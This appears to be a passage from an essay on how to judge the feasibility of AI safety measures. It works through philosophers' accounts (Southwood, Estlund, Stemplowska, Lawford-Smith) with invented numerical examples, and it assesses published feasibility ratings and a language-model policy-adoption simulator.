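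Much of this disagreement goes away once the outcome has a deadline. In 1985 the chance of legalisation by 1990 was surely close to zero, but the chance by 2015 may have been much higher. The claim that a moratorium is "2% feasible" is likewise incomplete without a deadline.

Legislators can sometimes get around opposition to a law by delaying when it takes effect. Silva discusses these "sunrise" laws, which meet less opposition because the people who would have fought an immediate change have less to lose from one that is years away. Silva's example is a constitutional amendment, passed today and effective in 50 years, that bans advertising for meat. A law that applied only to AI systems far more capable than any on sale might meet less resistance for the same reason. However, a later legislature may repeal a sunrise law before it takes effect. Silva thinks this would be easy in Britain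 and very hard for an amendment to the American constitution.

### Ranking three measures

Suppose a funder can support only one of three measures, which are a new test at one company (A), a national law on reporting accidents (B), and an international agreement (C). All three cost the same and do no harm if they fail. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Expected value × chance |
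|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 6.4 |
| C | 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 1.0 |

All three are feasible by the existence standard, but only A is feasible with a threshold of 0.5. The graded standard ranks them A, B, C, and ranking by expected value reverses that order.

C ranks first despite its 5% chance of success, but that low chance greatly reduces its lead. If both were certain to succeed, C would be worth ten times as much as B. With their actual chances, C's expected value is 20 and B's is 16. At a 3% chance, C's expected value would be 12, which would put it behind B, and at 2% it would be 8, behind A as well. Low feasibility therefore lowers a proposal's rank, but only a zero chance of success rules it out. Lawford-Smith accepts that an outcome with zero feasibility is never worth pursuing.

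Ranking measures by feasibility shows which is most likely to succeed, but that isn't necessarily the one to choose. The ranking settles the choice only when the measures are equally valuable. Carey describes this use of feasibility as a tiebreaker, for cases where people have already settled the other moral questions.

### Counting the odds twice

The last column of the table shows the result of multiplying by the chance of success a second time. A ranks first with 8.1, and C falls from first to a distant last.

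Few people would discount for feasibility twice on purpose, but a scoring sheet makes it easy to do by accident. Suppose the sheet multiplies a score for expected impact by a score for feasibility. A careful assessor will already have discounted C's expected impact, because an agreement that probably won't happen can't be expected to achieve much. The feasibility score then applies the same discount again, so the total is p² × v instead of p × v.

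Squaring the probability hardly affects measures that are likely to succeed but sharply lowers the scores of the rest. A keeps 90% of its expected value and C keeps 5%. C has a higher expected value than A if its success is worth more than 180, but to score higher on the sheet, its success would have to be worth more than 3,240. A funder who used such a sheet for years would end up with a long list of small, safe projects and might never realise why. Adding the two columns instead of multiplying them still penalises the same weakness twice.

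The overlap can also be partial. Suppose B has an 80% chance of becoming law within the funder's deadline and a 50% chance of then working as intended, so its overall chance of success is 40%. One assessor enters 0.4 for feasibility. Another halves the impact from 40 to 20 because reporting offices may be badly run. The product is 8 instead of 16, because both assessors allowed for bad administration.

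The simplest way to avoid counting a doubt twice is to label the impact column "value if the measure succeeds" and put every doubt about success in the feasibility column. Adoption, implementation and risk reduction can also have separate columns, as long as each doubt goes in only one of them. Dung's separation of feasibility from beneficence serves the same purpose.

A funder may have good reason to be extra cautious about failure, for instance if one more public failure would end its work. It can then further penalize measures that are unlikely to succeed, but it should choose the size of that penalty deliberately rather than leave it to how the spreadsheet happens to be set up.

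### A minimum chance as a constraint

A threshold can also be part of a calculation. The rule is to choose the most valuable measure among those whose chance of success reaches a set level, α:

maximise v(m), subject to p(m) ≥ α

Here m is a measure, v(m) is its value if it succeeds, and p(m) is its chance of success. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning problems, have used such constraints since the 1950s under the name chance-constrained programming. For example, an electricity company might look for the cheapest set of power stations that will meet demand with a probability of at least 99.9%, rather than 100%, because no number of power stations would guarantee meeting demand.

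The choice among the three measures depends entirely on α. When α is 0.5, only A qualifies. At 0.3, both A and B qualify, and the rule selects B because it is more valuable. At 0.05 the rule selects C, and at 0.95 none of them qualifies.

With α at 0.5, the funder gets a 90% chance of achieving something but gives up 11 units of expected value, the difference between C's 20 and A's 9. The rule also protects the funder from inflated claims about value. If C's supporters claimed that success would be worth 4,000 instead of 400, C's expected value would rise to 200, but C would still fail the threshold. However, supporters could also inflate the chance of success. B's supporters would only need to raise their estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 to get B accepted, and such a small exaggeration is hard to spot.

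The rule also ignores how far a measure's probability of success exceeds the threshold α. If α is 0.5, a measure with a 51% chance of producing 41 units of value and another with a 99% chance of producing 40 both qualify. The rule selects the first, although its expected value is about 21 units and the second's is nearly 40. Planners can avoid this by maximising expected value among the measures that qualify.

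It also matters whether the constraint applies to each part or to the whole. The electricity company requires the whole system, rather than each power station, to work 99.9% of the time, and uses spare stations to achieve this. If a funder could afford two measures like B, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. With five it would be about 92%. A funder who applied a 50% threshold to each measure would reject all five, even though the chance that at least one succeeds is slightly higher than A's chance of success.

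### How much effort, and alongside what else?

Hamlin criticises the two tests, without setting out to refute them, for passing the difficulty on to the ideas of trying and of hard and soft constraints. In his example, nobody can run 100 metres in five seconds, and many people could run it in fifty. For times in between, whether someone can do it depends on what trying involves, which could be running flat out on the day or training for years as a sprinter.

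The scalar test doesn't specify how much effort to assume, and this gap directly affects AI research. A team might have a 5% chance of finding a reliable way to detect deception in AI models if it worked for a month, and a 40% chance if it worked for three years. Neither figure is *the* feasibility of the project. The remedy is to state the effort along with the chance, and to count that effort against the measure when comparing it with others.

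Someone who trains full-time as a sprinter has little time for anything else. Hamlin therefore wants to know which actions are co-feasible, meaning that people can carry them all out together. If a company has ten safety engineers, and one project needs seven of them while another needs six, each project may look very likely to succeed on its own, but the company can't run both at once.

Wiens builds this requirement into feasibility from the start, which Silva finds bizarre. Someone asking whether it is feasible to bake a chocolate cake next Sunday doesn't check whether they could also make every other dish they like. Silva would assess each goal on its own and consider combinations of goals only when deciding what to do all things considered. Silva adds that resources belong to particular agents. Volunteers with day jobs may have to choose between campaigning for electoral reform and campaigning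 for healthcare reform, while a senator can support a healthcare bill just by voting for it.

Silva's order of work is sensible, but the second stage can change the results of the first. Some goals become less feasible when people pursue them together, and Silva points out that others become more feasible. For example, a national law that makes companies report their computing power could make an international agreement easier to check. A list that gives each measure a separate percentage is therefore only a starting point for a plan.

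### Which facts stay fixed?

"Feasible" may have no single privileged meaning to measure, because people ordinarily use the word with different things held fixed. If the present leaders, public opinion and inspection technology stay the same, the chance of achieving a moratorium might be 1%. If opinion and technology can change over twenty years, it might be 15%. It might be much higher if only the laws of nature and the basic facts of human psychology are held fixed.

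Which facts to take as given also depends on the decision. A small party deciding whether to put a bill before the current parliament should take the other parties' positions as given. But if it is planning a long campaign to change public opinion, it shouldn't treat that opinion as fixed. So a critic who rejects a proposal as infeasible has to say which facts make it so, and why the people proposing it must take those facts as given.

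Hamlin draws a related distinction between what the laws of nature allow and what is feasible given people's current knowledge. The laws of nature allowed space flight in the early twentieth century, but people did not yet know how to achieve it. Similarly, a method of verifying an AI treaty might be possible in principle but infeasible until somebody invents it.

This is a good argument against treating feasibility as a single hurdle that every proposal has to clear. It is weaker against the graded standard, because anyone who gives a conditional probability has to state its conditions anyway. People choosing between measures can also estimate how likely public opinion is to change, and how likely the measure would be to succeed in each case, instead of assuming that opinion is either fixed or free to change. If opinion has a 20% chance of shifting, and the measure would succeed 30% of the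 time if it did and 1% of the time if it didn't, the overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 6.8%.

### A place on the menu, or a place in the ranking?

Southwood thinks feasibility only determines which options are worth deliberating about, and shouldn't be used to rank them. He compares this to legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass a law requiring moped riders in Australia to have a licence, but not one requiring skateboarders in New Zealand to wear helmets.

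Which options are feasible depends on the facts, not on what people believe. Suppose that rescuers are planning to save ten miners who they reasonably believe are alive, but the mine has already collapsed and killed them all. The rescuers are behaving rationally, but saving the miners was never one of their options. This makes feasibility harder to use as a guide, because planners have only their evidence to rely on.

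Southwood could accept the whole calculation for A, B and C. He would first decide whether C is a serious option. If it is, he could use its 5% chance to compare it with A and B, but he wouldn't call that a judgment of feasibility. This avoids double counting, because C is either excluded or compared at its full expected value of 20.

He also allows that the chance of success an option needs to count as feasible may vary with the stakes. His account would then lose some of its appeal, because he wants people with opposed values to be able to agree about what is feasible. If the threshold depends on the stakes, someone who expects superintelligence to cause a catastrophe may accept a 5% chance as enough, while someone who expects it to cure diseases may insist on 50%. They would then disagree about whether a moratorium is feasible even if they agreed on every probability.

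Carey replies to Southwood that people use judgments of feasibility for several purposes, and that each purpose requires different facts. One purpose, which he takes from Wiens's account, is to compare a proposal with precedents. People sometimes call a proposal feasible because it resembles something that has already worked elsewhere, which gives them some reason to expect success. Carey accepts that speakers then have to make clear which kind of judgment they are making, but he considers this a minor drawback.

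For planning, the most important difference is between blame and prediction. Carey imagines activists who want to abolish capital punishment. They have good reason to think that appealing to human dignity will persuade too few voters, and that appealing to the cost of executions will persuade many more. The voters could respond to the first appeal, and the activists may blame them for not doing so, but it would be irresponsible to plan the campaign as if they would. The chance that people would succeed if they tried is enough for judging blame, but choosing a strategy also requires knowing how likely they are to try.

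Brennan and Southwood's lazy father had a 95% chance of success if he tried, but an overall chance of under 5%. A gap like that could change the order of the three measures. If B's 40% were only its chance of success given a serious attempt by parliament, and the chance of such an attempt were 25%, its overall chance would be 10%. Its expected value would fall from 16 to 4, moving B from second place to last.

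## Whose effort and cooperation may be assumed?

Brennan and Southwood's lazy father could easily reach his daughter's game, so they count going as feasible for him. Most philosophers who define feasibility by the chance of success agree, and they usually give similar examples. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, says that he is not going to dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. If feasibility were the chance that something will happen, the chicken dance would be infeasible. Southwood adds that Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, though it could do so without much trouble.

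The assumption that the agent tries also has a moral purpose. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to take it to the kerb. Bill has no phobia, compulsion or illness, and Estlund thinks it would be silly to excuse him. He then imagines everyone else making the same plea. If selfishness doesn't excuse Bill, it doesn't excuse him when everyone else is selfish too.

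The heads of ten AI companies might likewise say that they care too much about market share to delay a release for safety tests. None of them has a better excuse because the other nine share that motive. They could argue instead that a delay would achieve nothing because rivals will release their models anyway. That argument is different because it depends on what other people will do, and it may be a good one.

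In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Estlund defines a person as able to do something if she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. Stemplowska also assumes that the agent tries and doesn't give up too early. By this definition, a company that begins a two-year pause but drops it after three months because investors complain was able to pause for the full two years. But anyone forecasting how long the pause will last has to account for the investors.

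Estlund calls institutional proposals worthless if they ignore how people will actually tend to behave, but he wants to protect claims about what justice requires. One of his examples is an imaginary economy, designed by Joseph Carens, in which the state redistributes all income equally and citizens still have a duty to earn as much as they can. Even if people could never bring themselves to do this, Estlund says, their failure wouldn't refute a theory of justice that requires it. He doesn't suggest that any government should try the scheme. Nearly all AI safety measures are institutional proposals, so his argument can show that a company has a duty to test its models, but it doesn't make the company any more likely to test them.

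### When someone can't bring himself to try

Southwood describes a case in which it seems wrong to assume that the agent tries. Michael Phelps, the Olympic swimmer, has a pathological fear of jellyfish, and someone is drowning in water that contains harmless ones. Phelps could easily save the person if he went in, but his phobia prevents him from even trying. The rescue is feasible under Brennan and Southwood's threshold, which therefore gives Phelps no excuse for staying on the sand. That verdict seems mistaken to many people.

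Lawford-Smith makes an exception for very strong pathologies. She treats trying as a mental act, so a person can try and still fail because a phobia stops the attempt from having any effect. This would cover Phelps if he resolved to swim and then froze at the water's edge, but not if fear kept him from resolving to swim at all. Estlund, by contrast, uses *Reply to Wiens* (2015) to defend his claim that being unable to bring oneself to do something doesn't entail being unable to do it.

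Stemplowska proposes distinguishing people who can't try from people who merely don't want to by asking whether any conceivable incentive would get them to try, even one nobody could offer, such as immortality. She supposes that she normally can't make herself approach a spider but would do it if her child's happiness were at stake. In that case she could approach the spider all along, but ordinarily doesn't think it worth the distress. By contrast, an exhausted person eventually can't stay awake for any reward. By this test, saving the stranger is feasible for Phelps if he would swim out for his own child, but not if nothing would get him into the water.

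Stemplowska has to amend the test for people who refuse on principle. Perhaps no incentive would make a decent person commit murder, but murder is still feasible for them. She therefore asks whether the person would respond to some incentive if they didn't think the act was wrong.

Under the test, people's eagerness to do an act doesn't make it more feasible. She is eager to kiss her baby daughter and would hate to kiss a frog, but she could easily do either. Like Southwood, she excludes cost from feasibility, which for her depends only on difficulty. Kissing the frog would be unpleasant but not difficult, unlike cycling from Oxford to Heathrow with a friend on the bicycle.

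Suppose a chief executive says that the company "can't" hold a model back for six months of testing. The company is unwilling rather than unable if it would wait once a government compensated it for the lost sales, or once every rival had to wait too. Outsiders could also try to settle the matter by asking whether the company had made an effort in good faith, an idea Stemplowska finds in Wiens's work. She objects that people deceive themselves about their own efforts. A list of sacrifices can't prove that they really tried either, because one can always ask whether they would have succeeded by trying harder.

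But her test is very easy to pass, because the incentive need not exist. A company that would pause only for a trillion dollars passes it. Such a company has no excuse for failing to pause, but nobody should expect it to pause. Some incentives may also work but be wrong to use. Estlund's example is cutting off thieves' hands, which would be wrong even if it ended theft. A planner needs an incentive that somebody is able and morally permitted to use.

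### Other people's motives

Lawford-Smith assumes the effort of only one agent. She treats everyone else's motives as part of that agent's circumstances, so they count as soft constraints. When she was writing in 2012, it was highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, since he only had to decide to. It was not very feasible for Australia to take in North Korean immigrants, because Australia would have needed Kim to lift the restrictions and he wasn't going to. These judgments are consistent because they are about different agents.

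The feasibility of a treaty can differ between the governments that would sign it. As an invented example, suppose that an agreement between the United States and China to halt some kind of AI research would have an 80% chance of lasting if both governments tried, and no chance otherwise. If the United States tried, there would be a 25% chance that China would too. If China tried, there would be a 50% chance that the United States would too. The feasibility of the agreement is then 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for the United States and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% for China. Assuming that both governments try gives 80%, but neither government can rely on that figure.

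Other people's motives aren't necessarily fixed. Lawford-Smith points out that agents can use whatever influence they have over others. The 25% should therefore be the probability that China would try after the best approach the United States could make, including any concessions or offers of inspection.

It also matters whether a claim is about an outcome or about an agent. Lawford-Smith compares "it is feasible *that* Jonathan run 10 kilometres" with "it is feasible *for* Jonathan to run 10 kilometres". The first can be true because Stephanie can coerce him by threatening to put dairy products in his vegan meals. Similarly, if a regulator can force AI companies to run a safety test, it may be feasible that every AI company in the country runs one. But if the aim is for companies to test because they care about safety, the regulator's powers won't achieve it.

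Lawford-Smith recognises the awkward result that unreliable people escape the work of a joint project, because those planning it will sensibly arrange to do without anyone they don't trust. For the same reason, the organisers of a voluntary code might leave out an AI company with a record of breaking promises. She says that such people may still deserve blame for being unreliable, and may have other duties because of it, but that the project is more feasible without them.

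### Professor Procrastinate

People can also be unreliable partners to themselves. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith devised in the 1970s. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper that will soon be a job talk. There are three possible results:

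- The professor agrees and writes the comments, and the student gets a first-rate job.
- The professor declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else, and a second-rate job follows.
- The professor agrees but writes nothing, and the student gets no job at all.

The professor is perfectly able to write the comments. But if she agrees, she will put the work off and never do it.

Philosophers called possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she ought to decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed.

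Critics of actualism mainly complain that it lets people off too easily, since the professor escapes a duty through her own laziness. The main complaint against possibilism is that following it may bring about the worst result of all. A friend who knew the professor's habits would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman reply that good advice need not be true. For example, we should tell a child to turn left if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right and he always does the opposite of what he is told.

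Many possibilists add that the professor has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline given that she won't write them. Estlund makes a similar distinction, and calls a requirement "concessive" if it takes some wrongdoing for granted. The concessive requirement to decline arises only because the professor is going to neglect the requirement to agree and write, so she can follow the friend's advice and still be at fault.

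Estlund applies this to whole societies. Justice may require a society to build certain institutions and comply with them, but if people won't comply, perhaps the society shouldn't build them. In the earlier article, he compares such institutions to steak sauce, which is good to have with steak but not necessarily without it.

The dispute matters for AI companies that make promises. Suppose a company is considering a public promise to halt training if its models show a certain dangerous ability. If it makes the promise and keeps it, the result is worth 100. If it promises nothing, the legislature passes a weak law, worth 60. If it promises, the legislature relies on the promise and passes no law, so breaking the promise would make the result worth 0. If the company is certain to break the promise, it is in the professor's position, and it does less harm by promising nothing.

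The standard case assumes that there is already a fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a middle way between actualism and possibilism for people whose future free choices are still open. We can include an open future by giving the company a chance p of keeping its promise. With these invented values, promising is then worth 100 × p, which is more than 60 only when p is above 60%. To estimate p, an honest adviser would ask how the company behaved the last time it was under pressure.

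When choosing measures, then, we should include the agent's own predictable failures in the odds without using the odds to excuse them. In the essay where she introduced the professor, Smith also suggested that a person is able today to do something later only if wanting today to do it would get it done. If nothing the professor could want today would produce the comments next month, she has to look for something she can settle today, such as finding the student another reader.

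### Companies, states and industries

What it means to try is fairly clear for a professor but often unclear for a large group. Stemplowska asks whether it is feasible for everyone on Earth who is physically able to touch their own nose next Tuesday to do so. If they all tried, nearly all would succeed, so an account that assumes trying makes this more feasible than a football team's plan to score a goal. Such an account would also favour bringing about world peace by having everybody be kind to one another over reforming the United Nations' peacekeeping force.

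These results are absurd because the people concerned have no way of deciding anything together. Most of them would never find out that anyone wanted them to touch their noses. Stemplowska therefore adds the condition that people must be able to learn what to do, or at least that somebody needs them to do their part, from something other than the imaginary incentive.

She illustrates the point with two people in separate rooms, each with 1,000 numbered buttons. They can save a third person's life only by pressing the same number, and they can't communicate. If they choose at random, their chance is one in 1,000, even though pressing a button is easy and both are trying. Real people might do better, because many would guess that the other would press number 1. If the two could make a single phone call, they would almost certainly succeed.

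Estlund gives an example of two doctors, Slice and Patch, whose patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonising. Each doctor is going golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, since nobody will stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch. Neither seems to do anything wrong, but the patient dies needlessly. Estlund's solution is a "plural requirement", which applies to the pair of actions without being either doctor's own duty. If one doctor does his part, the other has to do his, and it ought to be the case that both do.

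Stemplowska disagrees. She assumes that the doctors can't contact each other and that each has good reason to expect the other to be absent. In that case, saving the patient isn't feasible for either of them, and neither has left the patient to die. But if Slice had some means of bringing Patch to the hospital, he would be wrong to go golfing. Two AI companies that each refuse to slow down because the other won't are closer to this second case, since their executives can talk to each other or ask a government to set a rule for both. A company that has never tried either can't claim that cooperation was beyond its control.

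Anyone estimating feasibility must also decide which part of a group is the agent. Suppose an American president negotiates an AI treaty that most senators oppose. If the agent is the president's administration, the Senate's opposition is part of the circumstances and greatly lowers the chance of success. If the agent is the United States as a whole, that opposition can look like a failure to try, so a calculation that assumes the agent tries leaves it out. Advocates who plan to lobby the White House need the first calculation.

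An industry usually has no procedure for making decisions, so "the AI industry could slow down if it tried" doesn't describe an attempt that anyone could make. One remedy is to restate the claim about named agents, such as a trade association that adopts a code or a regulator that issues licences. Southwood warns that this may leave something out, because each member of a group may be able to do their part while the members are unable to work together, and because some institutions come about without anybody setting them up. He suggests that the only realistic prospect of democracy in Equatorial Guinea may be gradual evolution, supported by social norms. Safety testing could also spread through an industry as engineers changed jobs and took their habits with them. A forecast can include that possibility, but a campaigner can't ask an agent to carry it out.

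### From persuasion to a safer world

In *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, Dung defines the feasibility of an approach relative to a particular agent as the probability that the approach is implemented if that agent tries to implement it. Overall feasibility also depends on how hard it is to convince the agent to try. If a person wants their household to recycle and would certainly succeed if they tried, the change has maximum feasibility. A change that might happen only if the entire American government tried to enact it is less feasible.

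Dung includes persuasion because he wants to know whether advocating an approach is likely to succeed. This makes his overall measure very different from the one that Estlund's chicken dance example supports. If nobody could ever persuade Estlund to dance, the dance would score very high on feasibility relative to Estlund, but close to zero on Dung's overall measure.

Most measures need help from other parties, and Fernandez and colleagues warn against assuming that those parties will give it. Persuading one government to seek a treaty doesn't persuade the others to sign it. The possibility that they refuse has to lower the estimate somewhere, most naturally in the probability that the first government's attempt succeeds.

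Dung gives no formula for combining the two parts. If nothing happens unless the agent tries, they can be multiplied. Adding the chance that the measure works gives a chain like the earlier one, but starting with persuasion instead of adoption:

P(success) = P(persuaded) × P(carried out, if tried) × P(works, if carried out)

"Persuaded" here means the agent makes a serious attempt. The table, again using invented figures, compares a treaty that one government would have to propose with a safety measure at one company.

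| Measure | Persuaded | Carried out, if tried | Works, if carried out | Whole chain | If the agent tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Company measure | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.24 |

Over the whole chain, the company measure is almost three times as likely to succeed as the treaty. If we assume the agent's effort, the first factor drops out and the treaty is more likely to succeed, with a probability of 0.30 compared with 0.24 for the company measure.

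An advocate who has to win over the government or the company needs the whole chain of probabilities, and should also estimate how likely each is to act without a campaign. If the company already had a 60% chance of acting, a campaign that raised this to 70% would add only 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.024 to the chance of success. A campaign that raised the government's chance of acting from 5% to 20% would add 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, so the advocate might do more good by working on the treaty.

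A government deciding whether to propose the treaty should use the 0.30 figure. It would be odd for ministers to repeat Bill's excuse and reject the treaty because they will probably refuse to propose it. But the 0.30 must account for the chance that other governments will refuse and the chance that their own will lose interest after a year.

The relevant figure depends on the criticism. Someone who thinks the treaty will never come into force should cite the first two factors, which give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Someone who thinks it would be useless even if every state obeyed it should dispute the 0.6. Citing the 0.2 doesn't answer someone who blames the government for not trying, because the government's reluctance is what they are complaining about. Published ratings that take political will for granted also leave out the first factor, so they are more useful to a willing government than to an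 advocate.

Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it. The overall chance that the treaty is carried out is 0.1, which already includes the difficulty of persuading the government. An assessor who entered 0.1 in the second column instead of 0.5 would get 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012, a fifth of the correct answer.

A less obvious mistake is to estimate the later factors under today's conditions. Suppose the government will propose the treaty only after a serious AI accident, which has a 20% chance of happening. After an accident, other governments would also be frightened, and a proposed treaty would have a 50% chance of being carried out. Without one, the chance would be 10%. The average over both cases is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%. But the government will propose the treaty only if there is an accident, so the right figure is 50%. Using the average would lower the estimate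 of the treaty's overall chance of success from 6% to about 2%.

How an advocate persuades an agent can also change the later factors. The company might be more willing to adopt its measure if the advocate agreed to remove the hardest tests. This could raise the first factor, the chance that the company agrees, from 0.7 to 0.9 but lower the chance that the measure works from 0.3 to 0.1. The overall chance of success would then fall from 16.8% to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 7.2%.

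## How well can anyone estimate the odds?

The probabilities in the worked examples so far were invented. Published work on AI measures mostly gives ratings instead of numbers, and nearly every rating depends on some assumption.

In January 2023, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues published *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a paper on how to stop people from using language models for covert propaganda. They judged each countermeasure's technical feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build it, separately from its social feasibility, meaning whether politics, law and existing institutions would allow it if someone could. For example, rival companies might easily write software for sharing data on suspicious accounts but never agree to use it.

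Other work has asked about technical feasibility but not social feasibility. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts considered many of them effective and technically feasible, and rated incident reporting, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments especially highly. But an expert can agree that an audit is technically feasible and still doubt that any legislature will require one, or that a company will show the auditors enough to make it useful. The survey is therefore little help in estimating the first factor, the chance that persuasion succeeds.

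*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves social obstacles out of its high, medium and low ratings by assuming the kind of political will that followed 9/11. It also estimates how long each mechanism would take to design and introduce, and given that assumption, most of the time is for technical research. A registry of who owns AI chips and where they are is rated "high", with an estimate of less than a year. A tamper-proof device attached to each chip, which would let inspectors check what the chip is doing without seeing private data, is rated "medium", with an estimate of two to five years. Outside the ratings, the paper acknowledges that millions of AI chips already exist with no central record, and that countries may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres.

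The ratings also don't measure how well a mechanism would catch cheats, which in this case are states that could spend billions of dollars on evasion. Locating chips by satellite navigation is rated "medium", although the signals are easy to fake, according to the accompanying note.

To turn such a rating into overall odds, a reader has to account for the factors it leaves out, such as whether the necessary political will appears. If "high" meant a 90% chance of building the mechanism given that political will, and the political will had a 10% chance of appearing, the chance of having the mechanism would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. That figure doesn't account for whether the mechanism would work. Both the 90% and the 10% are invented, since the ratings have no percentages attached.

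### Three errors

Even a rater who knows exactly what to assume can misjudge feasibility. Southwood describes three common errors, using the example of a carbon-neutral economy.

One mistake is to call something infeasible because it is unlikely to happen, like saying that the lazy father can't get to the hockey game when he could but probably won't. In a survey, an expert who expects no government to require audits may mark them "infeasible", while a colleague who expects the same marks them "feasible" because companies could easily arrange them. The average of the two answers would have no clear meaning.

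People also call measures infeasible because they think them wrong or too costly. An expert who believes licensing would entrench the largest AI companies may underestimate the feasibility of a licensing law, without noticing that the objection has nothing to do with whether the law could pass or work.

The third error, which Southwood calls substantive slippage, is to reject a proposal because a stricter version of it fails. For example, people decide that a carbon-neutral economy is infeasible when they have only considered one without higher petrol prices. In a sample AI policy briefing written by Le and colleagues' policy simulator, a licence requirement for training the most advanced models has a 4% chance of passing. Phasing the requirement in over three years, with support for affected workers, raises its overall score from 0.03 to 0.19. Even if those figures are unreliable, a critic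 who has considered only an immediate requirement hasn't yet assessed licensing as a whole.

Supporters can make the same mistake in reverse by quoting the phased version's chance of passing together with the benefits of the immediate one, even though the phased version allows three years of unlicensed training, which could do a lot of harm. Both mistakes can be avoided by writing down the exact version before anyone rates it and asking about its chances and its merits separately.

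Better expertise may not correct these errors. Southwood thinks social science is arguably the most reliable way to judge feasibility, but finds it full of value judgments and doubtful assumptions about what motivates people.

### Simulated politicians and voters

One way to get an actual number is to simulate the people whose decisions matter. In an appendix, Le and colleagues describe an early system, since replaced, that does this with a language model. The model plays each stakeholder in turn. Its politicians care most about re-election, its voters about jobs, the cost of living, healthcare and personal safety, and its AI companies about profit, market share and speed. The general form of a stakeholder's incentives is a weighted sum:

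U = α × re-election + β × party + γ × economy + δ × national security + ε × safety

The Greek letters are weights, and ε, the weight on AI safety, is usually not the largest. Each simulated stakeholder rates its stance on the proposed measure from −2 to +2, and also rates how important AI currently is to it. A simulated government then weights the stances by each group's electoral power and estimates the probability that the measure will be adopted.

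The probability depends heavily on the circumstances described to the model. Le and colleagues compared requiring a licence to train frontier models (the most capable ones) with a lighter requirement to report large training runs.

| Circumstances | Licence | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a niche issue | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Just after an attack on the power grid | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| High unemployment blamed on AI | 0.72 | 0.72 |
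| Shrinking economy, with AI driving growth | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Before an election | 0.18 | 0.62 |

They advise readers to trust the order and the direction of change instead of the exact values. That is wise, because four values (0.08, 0.18, 0.72 and 0.82) make up nine of the ten entries. The model's estimates seem to be a few verbal grades, such as "very unlikely" and "likely", written as decimals.

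A language model's forecast for a famous bill may also come from training data that includes the outcome. To test for this, Le and colleagues took five real cases and reversed the decisive incentive in each. The forecast chance of adoption for a vetoed licensing bill rose to 0.82 when they moved the bill to one week after a catastrophic AI attack. The chance for a ban on election deepfakes (faked recordings of candidates), which had passed, fell to 0.30 when the public was unaware of the problem and compliance was expensive. All five forecasts moved in the expected direction. The system was also right on all eight invented cases, which were set in fictional countries or states and so had no real outcome in the training data.

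These results are good evidence that the model wasn't just repeating what had happened, but much weaker evidence that its forecasts are correct, because nobody knows whether the vetoed bill would have passed after an attack. Legislators might have blamed a foreign government and spent the money on defence. The designers decided what the right answers were, so the test mainly shows that the model's forecasts match their view of how politics works.

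### Multiplying adoption by effectiveness

An adopted measure may still have no effect, so the system multiplies the measure's probability of adoption by an effectiveness score. Le and colleagues assigned these scores by hand, with 0.8 for high effectiveness, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for low.

| Measure | Adoption | Effectiveness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI voices in unsolicited calls | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
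| Disclosure of deepfakes in elections | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Anti-discrimination audits | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Voluntary commitments by companies | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| Licence for frontier models | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| Broad liability for AI harms | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The voluntary commitments show why the multiplication is useful. They are the most likely to be adopted, but nothing in them makes companies comply, so they drop to fourth place.

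Le and colleagues call the product an expected value, but it leaves out the size of the harm. The ban on AI voices and the frontier licence both score 0.8 for effectiveness, although the ban is meant to stop telephone scams and the licence to prevent a possible catastrophe. The ban's product is about ten times the licence's (0.656 against 0.064 before rounding). The licence would have the higher expected value if preventing the catastrophe were worth more than about ten times as much as preventing the scams.

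The adoption estimates also vary. The licence has an 8% chance of adoption here and 4% in the sample briefing, while voluntary commitments have 85% here and 60% in the briefing. An error of four percentage points hardly matters for a measure that will probably pass, but it doubles or halves the result for the licence.

### How the forecasts compare with real outcomes

Le and colleagues tested the early system on 48 real decisions about AI from 2023 to 2025, which they described neutrally and without names. It was right in 37 (77%). It scored 95% on cases where the incentives were clear and 66% on the harder ones. When a different model reworded the descriptions without changing any facts, accuracy ranged from 73% to 81%.

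The scoring was somewhat generous. If a case was still pending or only partly adopted, any forecast between 25% and 75% counted as correct, so a vague forecast could earn points. The misses were concentrated among non-binding international declarations and laws that were the first of their kind. The system gave one such law, against AI discrimination, a 35% chance of passing, and it passed. This weakness matters for judging new safety measures, because many of them would also be the first of their kind.

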